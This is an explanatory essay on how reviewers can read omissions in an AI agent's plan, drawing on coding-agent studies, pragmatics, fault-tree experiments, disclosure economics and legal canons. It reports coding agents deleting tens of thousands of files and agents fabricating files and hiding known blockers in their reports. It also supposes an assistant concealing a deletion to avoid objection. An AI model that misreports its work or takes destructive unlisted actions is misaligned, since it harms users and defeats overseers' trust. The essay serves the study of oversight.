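| Model | Reproduction removed from the plan | Final summary added | Running existing tests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Devstral-small | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, a step the standard plan does not mention. Liu and colleagues consider this good practice. Once the plan listed this step, fidelity rose to 1.00 for every model. Much of the unlisted activity was therefore routine and harmless, like the logins in the database plan.

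The study comes closest to testing what an omission means with the plan without a reproduction phase. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still tried to reproduce bugs under this plan, though less consistently than with no plan. A reviewer who assumed they would skip that step because the plan left it out would often have been wrong.

The DeepSeek models showed the opposite fault. Under the standard plan, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.99 for fidelity but often skipped phases or performed them out of order. Compliance was also 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, where the bugs are harder and the models are less likely to have seen them in training. Liu and colleagues suspect that in long runs the plan competes for the model's attention with accumulating error messages and file contents. Repeating the plan every five steps made agents more successful, but clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3.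 Departing from the plan wasn't always a mistake. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs, and agents sometimes failed with a plan because the test they had written to reproduce the bug was wrong, then fixed the bug without a plan. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates may be out of date.

### A mirror with 614 links in it

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the developer was using it to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data, and most of the repairs went well. The problem involved a copy of the project that SC Media UK calls a testing environment.

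The fullest account is by Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The new script left the junctions intact but followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. The log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

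TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the story depends on the developer's own analysis, in a Reddit post the developer has since deleted. Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost. Antipov mentions no plan or warning before the script ran. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

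Suppose the agent had first sent a plan to delete the old mirror and then copy the project into a new one. Both statements would have been true, and the developer would probably have approved the plan, inferring that the live project was safe. The agent would apparently have believed that too. In the database example, the manager was wrong about the deletion because the assistant left out a step it intended to take. Here the agent would have listed every step it intended, and one of them would still have destroyed the project.

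If the agent had understood the junctions, it would probably have written a different script rather than add a warning that the script would also delete 48,000 live files. In most cases of unforeseen damage, an author who knew more would change the plan itself, not just its wording. So "Have you left anything out?" is a poor question for a reviewer to ask, because the agent could have answered no in good faith. Asking what the agent had checked before writing the deletion script would have been more likely to expose the problem.

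The agent could probably have found this out. Junctions are a standard feature of Windows, which marks them so that a script can tell them from ordinary folders before entering. The danger is well known. The Cadzow Knowledgebase, an online guide, warns that the mirroring option of Robocopy, a Windows copying tool, will follow a junction in the destination folder and remove or replace the files it leads to. Listing the mirror's contents would have shown that some of its folders were links. But the agent had to think to look, and how much to blame it for not doing so is a separate question.

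In other cases, authors did not know what even their own commands would do. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a developer lost a home directory to a safety test. According to *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), the developer had asked for a script to clear away temporary folders without touching files in use. A Claude model tested the script's protections and confirmed that the script would refuse to delete the home directory. The model then cleaned up by deleting whatever path was stored in a variable, which still held the path of the home directory. "Delete the temporary test files" would have accurately described what the model meant to do.

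An agent may not understand what it has done even afterwards. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that an agent tried to delete one temporary folder and instead deleted files across the whole drive. The user blames a backslash just before the command's closing quotation mark, combined with the agent working inside the folder it was deleting. Windows recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The agent concluded that the cleanup had failed, although the error messages already listed folders far outside its target.

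### How far the silence reaches

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the author's knowledge. Let p be the manager's belief, before reading the plan, that some important effect will occur, and let k be the chance that the author knows whether it will. Assume that an author who knows the effect is coming always lists it, and that an author who doesn't know never does. After reading a plan that omits the effect, the manager should believe in it with probability

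$$\frac{p(1-k)}{1-pk}$$

For an effect that the manager thought 20% likely, such as the ten minutes offline, the results are:

| Chance that the author knows | Manager's belief after the plan omits it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% |

The deletion of the old table belongs near the top because the assistant decides whether to do it. If the assistant is honest and has settled the matter, the manager can take silence as a "no". An author with something to hide doesn't list everything it knows, so k gives no protection in that case.

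The junctions and the offline period are middle cases, because the author could have checked them. Here k is the chance that it did, and one extra line in the plan can raise it. "I read the application's settings, and it can switch databases without restarting" raises k for the offline period but not for the junctions, which are links in the file system. Leaving a step out is also evidence that the author doesn't know about it. If an engineer is 90% sure that step 3 forces a restart, and thinks the assistant is as likely as not to know, then after reading a plan that doesn't mention a restart the engineer should still be 82% sure that step 3 forces one. The engineer should also be 91% sure that the assistant doesn't know whether it does.

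No author can know all of a plan's effects when writing it, such as how the new database will handle next Monday's traffic. If the plan doesn't mention an effect like this, the manager has no reason to think it more or less likely, and questioning the author won't produce a better answer. The manager can instead limit any damage, for example by moving a tenth of the customers first.

An author's knowledge also changes during the work. When the new database rejects those badly formatted dates, the assistant learns something it could not have put in the plan. The manager approved a list with no line about editing customer records, and will hear of the change only if the assistant stops to report it.

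## Missing steps that reviewers never think of

The agent that wrote the script to delete the old mirror apparently never thought about junctions, and a developer reading its plan might not have either. Similarly, a manager can approve the four-line database plan without ever thinking about the old table, and so without forming any opinion on whether it is safe.

One manager takes the plan to imply that the table will stay, while another never thinks about the table. Both approve the plan and are surprised when the table is deleted. If someone had asked them about the table just after they read the plan, the first would have said, "It's staying, there was nothing in the plan about deleting it," and the second, "I hadn't thought of that."

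### Asking about the table

If an experiment shows people the plan and asks whether the assistant will delete the old table, the question itself brings the deletion to mind. A manager who had never thought about it may then recall that the plan doesn't mention it and conclude that it won't happen. So a confident "no" doesn't show what the manager believed when approving the plan.

A "no" might also come from background knowledge rather than the plan. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a movie that started at 2:30. Most people would agree that it did not finish at 2:30, but only because they know movies take time. Likewise, some managers would say the table will stay because they think tables usually do. To measure this, the experimenters would need a control group that hears about the migration but sees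 no plan.

A better design would give every manager a plan that opens with "This list may not be complete", which should discourage them from assuming that unlisted steps won't happen. Half of them would first read that some migrations end by deleting the old table. If those managers ask about the table much more often than the others, many of the others probably never thought it might be deleted.

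### Why a car won't start

A well-known experiment on cars by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) comes close to this design. It used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main figures.

The full tree had six branches for why a car fails to start: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief. A seventh covered all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a pruned tree that lacked three of the six branches. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

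Anyone who noticed that the ignition system was missing should have moved its share to "all other problems". In the table, "full correction" is the share "all other problems" would have received if readers had done this for every missing branch. "No correction" is the share it would have received if readers had forgotten the missing branches and scaled up the remaining ones to total 100.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the pruned tree: no correction | Full correction | Actual estimate |
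|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students answered almost exactly as if the missing branches didn't exist. They gave the battery a share of 43.2%, the same share that scaling up predicts. The second group did slightly better, though its missing branches included the battery, which students who saw the full tree considered the most common cause.

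The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. By the measure in the table, though, the mechanics made about a third of the full correction, compared with roughly 4% and 14% for the two groups of students. That advantage may be partly luck, because only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the pruned one. Even so, the mechanics mostly failed to allow for a missing ignition branch, although they repair ignition systems in their work.

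In a second study, readers of a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall than readers of the full tree did. If this applies to plans, leaving out the risky steps would make a reviewer less worried about the whole migration, as well as about those steps.

### The dispute over "all other problems"

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein explained the result by availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when examples come to mind easily. A diagram that omits the ignition system doesn't bring ignition faults to mind. In 1988 Edward Hirt and John Castellan objected that readers might instead be redefining the categories. Someone who thinks of a dead starter motor but finds no branch for the starting system might count it under "battery", which gives the cause some weight but under the wrong branch.

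The second study is evidence that redefinition isn't the whole explanation. People who saw pruned trees also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start, and moving a cause from one branch to another shouldn't change that rate.

An explanation much like an implicature also competes with availability. The instructions called the named branches "major" deficiencies, so a reader who trusted whoever drew the tree could reasonably infer that any omitted cause was minor, and so keep "all other problems" small. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this credibility explanation along with availability and ambiguity in the categories. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, had people generate causes to isolate availability, and had them sort causes into categories to measure ambiguity. They found that availability was a broad threat to such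 estimates and that ambiguity made matters worse. People had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree should contain, but credibility explained none of the underestimation.

The evidence from fault trees suggests that people overlook missing items because they don't think of them, rather than because they infer something from the omission. This applies only partly to plans, because a fault tree is a diagram to reason with, while a plan is a message from someone who is about to act. A plan's reviewer therefore has more reason to wonder why the author left something out.

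The later paper *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* suggests that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. "All other problems" would then start at about 14% in a tree with seven categories and at 25% in the pruned tree with four. The students could therefore have made their small corrections without thinking about what was missing. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

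### Products with missing details

Consumer researchers including David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes call the same weakness omission neglect. Shoppers who read a short, favorable description of a camera tend to form a strong opinion of it, even if the description leaves out something they care about, such as battery life. They should be less certain, and often are when prompted. Their judgments become more moderate when they have first seen another product described more fully, or when they know the type of product well. Kardes and colleagues have also reduced omission neglect by having people consider their own criteria before reading the description.

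A manager who reads two plans for the same migration, only one of which includes the line "delete the old table", could notice the missing step by comparing them, as a shopper can with two descriptions, but managers usually get one plan at a time.

### Expecting the unspoken

Inattention and implicature are connected because readers must think of an alternative before they can rule it out. Hu and colleagues describe two stages, determining the alternatives and then ruling them out. To test the first, they examined whether readers rule out an unstated alternative more readily when they have more reason to expect it.

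Hu and colleagues took their first set of data from Judith Degen, who had people read 1,363 sentences containing "some" from recorded telephone calls. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how close in meaning each sentence was to a version with "some, but not all". High ratings indicate a strong inference from "some" to "not all". Hu and colleagues then used a language model, BERT, to estimate how predictable "all" was in that slot of each sentence. The less predictable it was, the weaker the inference (a correlation of −0.40). The correlation was slightly stronger (−0.43) when they also counted words of similar meaning.

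They then looked at 148 pairs of words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant", from four earlier studies. How often readers took the weaker word to rule out the stronger one varied widely between pairs. In one study, everyone took "sometimes" to mean "not always", but only 4% took "ugly" to mean "not hideous". The predictability of the exact stronger word, as measured by the model GPT-2, explained some of this variation in only one of the four studies. Predictability that included words of similar meaning explained some of it in three, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.42. In the fourth, which was the smallest with 28 participants, the correlation was −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance.

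Correlations of this size leave more than 80% of the variation unexplained, and the researchers estimated readers' expectations with language models instead of measuring them. Still, the results suggest that people expect ideas more than particular words. A manager only needs to have in mind that the original table might disappear, not the command for dropping it.

Hu and colleagues discuss a version of the Rational Speech Act model in which the listener isn't sure which alternatives the speaker considered and averages over the possibilities. In the earlier example, a manager who thought a deletion 20% likely lowered that to about 10% after reading the bare list. If the manager sees only a 50% chance that the assistant considered adding a line about the table, the estimate drops to about 15% instead, and with a 10% chance it drops only to about 19%. These numbers describe a manager who has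 thought about deletion. One who hasn't may answer "maybe 20%" if asked, but will approve the plan as if the chance were zero.

A reviewer who has seen many migrations is more likely to think of the table's deletion and, finding no line about it in the plan, to conclude that the table will stay. Experience can therefore leave a reviewer confidently wrong about a step they would otherwise not have considered. Experience helps only if the reviewer then asks about the deletion.

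### AI reviewers and deleted lines

An AI system that reviews plans could have either problem. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a more basic skill in language models, finding what is missing when they have the original to compare. The test gave each model a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and asked it to list exactly the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences, and proposed code changes from GitHub.

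The scores below are F1 scores, which reward a model for finding the missing lines and penalize it for listing lines that are still there. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
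| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Current models are far stronger than these, so the scores are out of date, but a comparison within the same models may last longer. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, three of the models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code changes. A short program could find either the inserted or the removed lines perfectly.

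Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to link parts of a text, because a deleted line, unlike an added one, leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on code changes rose from 35.7 to 64.9. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the markers also show where to look and how many lines to find, which would help almost any reader.

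Models were worse at finding missing lines when fewer were missing, which suggests that a single serious step left out of a plan would be hard to notice. They also scored lower on poems and numbers when the instructions came after the documents instead of before, so knowing what to look for while reading seems to help. The order made little difference for code changes.

A reviewer has no original to compare a plan against, so they have to work out what a complete plan would contain and then notice what this one lacks. AbsenceBench tests only the second part, on exact lines of text. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out subtler omissions, such as missing evidence, and that solving it would not show that a model handles omissions well. It also isn't clear that a low score predicts bad reviews. A model that loses track of lines in a long poem might still know several dozen ways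 a database migration can go wrong, and a four-line plan is easy to keep track of. The harder task is probably choosing which of those problems to raise.

### Checklists and better wording

Better wording does little to help reviewers notice a step that nobody has thought of. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees*, the original article on the car experiments, reports that adding detail to a tree had only small effects on readers' judgments. Likewise, if the assistant's plan had explained how it would copy the customer table, the manager would have understood the copying better but still wouldn't have thought about the deletion.

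Naming the missing category works much better. Students who saw the starting system, ignition and mischief as separate branches attributed 39% of failures to them in total, while students who had to include all three under "all other problems" attributed 14% to that whole branch. For the database plan, a checklist could cover what the work will destroy, what information will leave the company, what will stop working and for how long, and what new access anyone will gain. The first three items cover the deletion, the outside checking service and the ten minutes offline. With the fourth, a reviewer would catch an assistant that creates an administrator account for itself.

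The assistant should answer each question in writing, because a manager who only keeps the questions in mind while reading may find nothing about destruction in the plan and take that as an answer. This is one reason for plan formats with fixed slots. A written checklist also gives an AI reviewer part of the missing original to compare with the plan item by item. Fu and colleagues warn that even this comparison may be unreliable in a model that is bad at noticing gaps.

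A checklist can also be incomplete. If it has no question about information leaving the company, the manager is no more likely to think of the outside service than without the checklist, and may be less likely after working through a list that looks thorough. Adding "Anything else?" at the end would probably not help much, because the students overlooked the ignition system even with a branch for all other problems in front of them.

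## Reading a plan whose author may be hiding something

Suppose the assistant knows it will delete the old table but leaves that step out of the plan because it expects the manager to object. The manager's reasoning then fails at move 3, which depends on the author being cooperative.

The manager has more reason to trust the four listed steps than to assume that nothing else will happen. To mislead the manager about the listed steps, the assistant would have to write something false, and the manager could find out by looking at the new database. The assistant can leave out the deletion without writing anything false, and if anyone notices, it can say that it forgot or thought the step went without saying. So a manager who starts to doubt the assistant's motives should first stop assuming that unlisted steps won't happen, and may reasonably go on believing that the assistant will copy the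 table and switch the application over.

### Understanding without believing

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people depend so heavily on communication that they need protection against others misinforming them, by accident or on purpose. They propose that humans have mental mechanisms for this, which they call epistemic vigilance. Some check the source, including whether the person knows what they are talking about and means well. Others check the content, such as whether a claim fits what the hearer already believes.

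A manager can check the step "Copy the customer table to the new database" both by comparing it with other facts and by considering how much to trust the author. If the plan doesn't mention deleting the old table, it makes no claim about that table, so the manager has very little to compare with other facts. What they conclude from the omission therefore depends mostly on their trust in the author.

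A vigilant hearer can still work out what a speaker wants them to believe, and then decline to believe it. People can also be vigilant without being distrustful. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still watch where everyone is going.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned whether vigilance has as large a role as this account gives it. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that speakers are honest largely because hearers check what they say. If so, a manager who never looks into omissions is likely to receive plans that leave more out.

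### Listening to an opponent

Grice didn't spell out what hearers should expect from an uncooperative speaker. In *Quantity implicatures in a competitive game*, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous derive from his account the prediction that rational hearers shouldn't expect such a speaker to be informative, so they shouldn't draw quantity implicatures. The account by Sperber and colleagues predicts that hearers draw the relevant implicatures anyway and may then decide not to believe them. In a companion study, *Scalar implicatures in non-cooperative contexts*, Pouscoulous and Dulcinati also consider the possibility that cooperation makes no difference to hearers.

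Few experiments have tested this. Those by Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, and an earlier one by Pryslopska (2013), suggest that listeners draw fewer implicatures from an uncooperative speaker than from a cooperative one. That counts against the idea that cooperation makes no difference, but it doesn't clearly favor Grice or Sperber, because someone who works out an implicature and rejects it can give the same answer as someone who never worked it out. The difference matters when reviewing a plan, because a manager who sees that the plan implies the old table will stay, and doubts it, can ask the assistant, while one who has drawn no conclusion about the table may not think to ask.

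Readers may still trust silence when they shouldn't. Fox's treasure-hunt organizer openly withholds information, yet players still read the hints exhaustively, probably because the organizer, though unhelpful, doesn't want to mislead them. An author who secretly stands to gain from the reader's mistake is a more serious problem, and harder to detect.

People also say less out of kindness. In the 2009 study that Pouscoulous and Dulcinati took as their model, Jean-François Bonnefon, Aidan Feeney and Gaëlle Villejoubert found that people were less likely to infer "not all" from "Some people hated your poem" than from "Some people loved your poem". Listeners realized that the speaker might be sparing their feelings. An assistant that tones down bad news to keep a manager happy leaves the same gaps in a plan as one that wants to hide misconduct.

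### What goes on the record

*Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) develops a theory of conversations in which the participants want different things, such as cross-examinations and political debates. In one of its examples, a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston answered that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal Swiss account. The US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction in 1973.

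Asher and Lascarides call an implicature safe when others can reliably treat it as a matter of public record. They model conversation as a game in which each player has preferences about the outcome, and they prove a correspondence between players whose preferences align and conversations where Gricean principles such as sincerity hold. When preferences diverge, hearers lose that guarantee and have to judge whether each implicature is safe. Bronston's implicature wasn't safe, because he had a reason to want the lawyer to draw it whether or not it was true.

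The same test applies to the plan. If the assistant simply wants what the manager wants, the manager can safely infer that the old table will stay. But if the company judges the assistant by how many migrations it finishes in a week, the assistant has a reason to avoid discussing the old table, and the manager shouldn't treat the omission as a statement that the table will stay. The assistant could avoid that discussion without malice, just by caring about approval a little more than the manager would want.

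### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that self-interest can make people disclose even unflattering facts. Suppose an inspector gives every migration a certificate with a safety score from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (harmless), and all five scores are equally common. A plan's author can show the manager the certificate or withhold it, but can't forge one. Every author wants the manager to think the score is high.

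If all authors withheld their certificates, the manager would assume an average score of 3. Authors with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing theirs. That leaves only authors with scores of 1, 2 and 3 withholding theirs, with an average of 2, so the 3s do better by showing theirs too. The remaining average is 1.5, so the 2s also show theirs. Only the 1s have nothing to gain by showing theirs, and the manager correctly reads a missing certificate as a 1. Economists call this unraveling.

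The argument that all authors will reveal their scores assumes that they can't forge certificates, that showing one takes no money or effort, and that the manager knows every author has one. If the inspector visits only half of the migrations, and the manager can't tell which, the manager should guess a score of about 2.6 when an author shows no certificate. Authors who scored a 1 or a 2 then stay silent, because they can pass for authors with no score.

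On this argument, silence about the old table ought to make a reader suspect that it will be deleted, while implied completeness suggests that it will be kept. Both inferences can be sound, because the meaning of silence depends on what an innocent author would have done. An author with a score of 5 would show the certificate, so leaving it out counts against the author. An author who isn't going to delete anything usually says nothing about deletion, because no plan can list everything that won't happen. Silence about deletion becomes suspicious once the manager has asked about it, or when the form has a box for it that the author has left blank.

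### Do people read silence as bad news?

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the unraveling argument in a laboratory game much like the one with certificates (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). One participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. Another, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the guess was, whatever the number was.

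Senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones, but the process stopped before full disclosure. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough of silence and guessed too high. Senders seem to have known this, since those who expected high guesses withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. The error can last because senders may have no reason to change. Suppose receivers always guess 2.5 when the sender says nothing. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do best by staying silent, so the true number behind silence averages 1.5 and receivers guess a full point too high.

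Repeated feedback helped, and Jin and colleagues conclude that many receivers are too trusting without it. Managers who approve plans rarely get such feedback, because an unlisted deletion is usually noticed only if someone later needs what was deleted. Telling managers afterwards what was missing from plans they approved would probably help more than general advice to be careful. According to a summary of the research published on the economics site VoxEU, policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means.

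Moviegoers make the same mistake when they buy tickets. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Distributors sometimes keep a film from critics before its release, which is usually a sign that the film is poor. Withholding films this way raised US box-office revenue by about 15%, apparently because some of the audience didn't take the missing reviews as a warning.

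### The deletion, with an author who might conceal it

A manager who suspects concealment can express the suspicion in numbers. Suppose authors are either open or concealing. An open author who plans to delete the old table mentions the deletion 95% of the time and otherwise forgets to. A concealing author who plans to delete it mentions the deletion 5% of the time. If neither plans a deletion, neither mentions the table. Before reading the plan, the manager thinks there is a 10% chance of a deletion.

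If the manager gives the author a 5% chance of being a concealing one, the chance that a coming deletion goes unmentioned is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. After a plan that doesn't mention the table, the chance of deletion is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.095}{0.1\times 0.095+0.9}\approx 1.0\%$$

The last column of the table shows how many silent plans the manager would have to investigate, on average, to find one hidden deletion.

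| Chance that the author is concealing | Chance of deletion after silence | Silent plans investigated per deletion found |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 181 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 96 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 19 |
| 100% | 9.5% | 10 |

A little suspicion of the author only slightly weakens what a reader can infer from a missing step. If the reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the author would hide a deletion, a plan that doesn't mention one still lowers the chance of deletion from 10% to about 1%. At 50%, the omission only roughly halves it.

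Now suppose the manager, who still sees a 5% chance that the assistant conceals steps, discovers that it deleted a table without listing the deletion. Open authors are 19 times as common as concealing ones, but concealing ones are 19 times as likely to leave a deletion out, so the manager's suspicion rises to 50%. If the next plan lists no deletion, the chance of one is then 5.3% instead of 1.0%. Discovering a second unlisted deletion would raise the suspicion to 95%.

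Trust returns much more slowly. Suppose the manager audits each migration afterwards, checking only for unlisted deletions. A clean result is almost as likely from a concealing author (90.5%) as from an open one (99.5%), since most migrations involve no deletion to hide. Suspicion would take about 31 clean audits in a row to fall from 50% back to 5%.

These results assume that the manager knows the rates and that the rates are the same for every step, and both assumptions are doubtful. A concealing author would hide the steps that the manager would refuse and list the harmless ones, which would also build trust easily. The calculation also assumes that both kinds of author delete tables equally often. If concealing authors delete half the time and open ones 10%, a manager with 5% suspicion who sees no deletion in the plan should put the chance of one at 3.1%, three times the earlier figure.

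### Omissions by AI systems

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests how AI agents behave when they run into problems they should report. The researchers took 200 simple reading, writing and searching tasks in fields such as economics, medicine and law, and made them go wrong by breaking or removing tools, leaving inputs incomplete, or asking for things that were only partly possible. In one case, an agent failed to download a file, so it made up the contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success.

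The 11 models tested often guessed results, swapped in a different source of information or fabricated files without telling the user. Instructions meant to prevent this helped only a little. Fabricating a file goes beyond omission, so this behavior also weakens the assumption that a suspicious manager can still believe what a report states.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on a purer kind of omission, which the company calls blocker deception. The card's safety overview, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. Extra instructions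 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This is more encouraging than the results on upward deception, though the tests and models differ.

The word "known" excludes the agent that never thought of junctions, but it doesn't establish a motive. A model may leave a missing file out of its report because reports of smooth work tended to earn better ratings in training, without anything like a wish to deceive.

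Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when models used a hint slipped into a question, their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues found that training models on human ratings made paltering more common. Paltering means giving a false impression with true statements, such as praising an investment's past returns and leaving out its risks.

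All of this evidence concerns reports and answers, so it doesn't show how often an AI system leaves an intended step out of a plan that a person must approve, and it can't supply the 95% and 5% in the manager's calculation. A model could easily do one more often than the other, because omitting an obstacle from a report hides a failure that has already happened, while omitting a deletion from a plan avoids a refusal.

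AI systems also don't fit well into two fixed kinds of author. The same model may be open while the work goes well and start omitting things when a tool breaks, and OpenAI's experience with Codex suggests that instructions can also change how often a model omits things. A manager would do better to estimate how likely concealment is in this kind of situation than to ask whether the assistant is honest.

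Many copies of a model also work at once. If one copy leaves a deletion out of its plan at one company, that is evidence about the copies working elsewhere, whereas one contractor's dishonesty is weak evidence about other contractors. But the evidence becomes outdated when the developer releases a new version, and the 31 clean audits may have to be repeated.

The incentives also differ. Unraveling depends on authors expecting readers to punish silence, and Sperber likewise explains honesty as a response to vigilant hearers. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones may face no consequences when a manager catches an omission. Pressure to be open therefore has to come mainly from training, which can penalize only the omissions that someone notices.

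### What distrust costs

If a manager assumes that every author is concealing something, a plan that doesn't mention the old table lowers the manager's estimate of the chance of deletion only from 10% to 9.5%, as the last row of the table shows. Even an open author's omissions then barely reassure the manager, so the author has to mention everything the manager might worry about, and the manager has to read a four-page plan instead of a four-line one.

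Checking everything also takes time. If investigating a plan that doesn't mention a deletion takes ten minutes and always uncovers a hidden one in time to stop it, a manager with 1% suspicion spends about 17 hours for each deletion found. At 5% suspicion, it takes a little over three hours. The check is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is larger than that. Losing the only good copy of the customer records would easily create more than 17 hours of work, so the manager should ask about the old table even when the assistant has given no cause for suspicion. If the risk were only ten minutes offline, and it were equally likely and equally hard to check, asking probably wouldn't be worth the time.

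## How the law reads lists

Unlike the manager, who can ask the assistant about the old table, a judge can rarely ask legislators what they meant by a statute. They may be dead, or may have voted for the same words with different things in mind. Courts rely instead on presumptions, called canons, about how people write lists. These canons are a useful check on the manager's reasoning because lawyers attack them whenever a client stands to lose by them.

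The canon closest to implied completeness is *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, Latin for "the expression of one thing is the exclusion of the other". When legislators list some things, a court that follows this canon presumes they meant to exclude the others. Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, gives the everyday example of a sign permitting pets in a park on weekdays, from which people usually conclude that they can't bring pets at weekends.

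The main reason for the canon is Grice's idea that a cooperative author who meant more would have listed more. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022), cite a more practical defense by William Eskridge and Philip Frickey, which is that even if ordinary speakers don't use lists this way, courts that usually follow the canon give drafters a reason to make their lists complete.

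Chen quotes two harsh critics of the canon. Max Radin complained that it contradicts most people's habits of speech, and Reed Dickerson that it merely describes, after the fact, what a court has already worked out from context. Cass Sunstein thought the canon helpful when one can plausibly assume that Congress considered all the alternatives. This condition is close to the competence assumption but more demanding, because the author must have had the relevant knowledge and also thought about each omitted item.

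### Three strikes in *Chevron v. Echazabal*

Mario Echazabal worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery. Chevron offered him a job twice but withdrew the offer each time, because a medical examination had found liver damage and its doctors said the refinery's toxins would make it worse. He sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Act allows job requirements that are job-related and consistent with business necessity, and says these "may include" a requirement that a worker not directly threaten the health or safety of "other individuals in the workplace". A regulation from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, also let employers turn away people whose work would endanger their own health.

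Echazabal argued that Congress, by mentioning only threats to others, had excluded threats to oneself. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in 2002. Justice David Souter, who wrote the opinion (available on FindLaw), counted three "strikes" against the inference.

The wording was one. "May include" introduces an example, which points away from a complete list.

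Souter also found no established series. He held that the canon needs things that go "hand in hand", so a reader notices when one is missing. Echazabal's best evidence was the commission's regulation under an earlier disability law, which had paired threats to oneself with threats to others. But three other agencies that applied the same law had not paired them. Congress had also reused the earlier law's wording knowing how the commission read it, so its silence on threats to oneself could mean approval of that reading as easily as disapproval.

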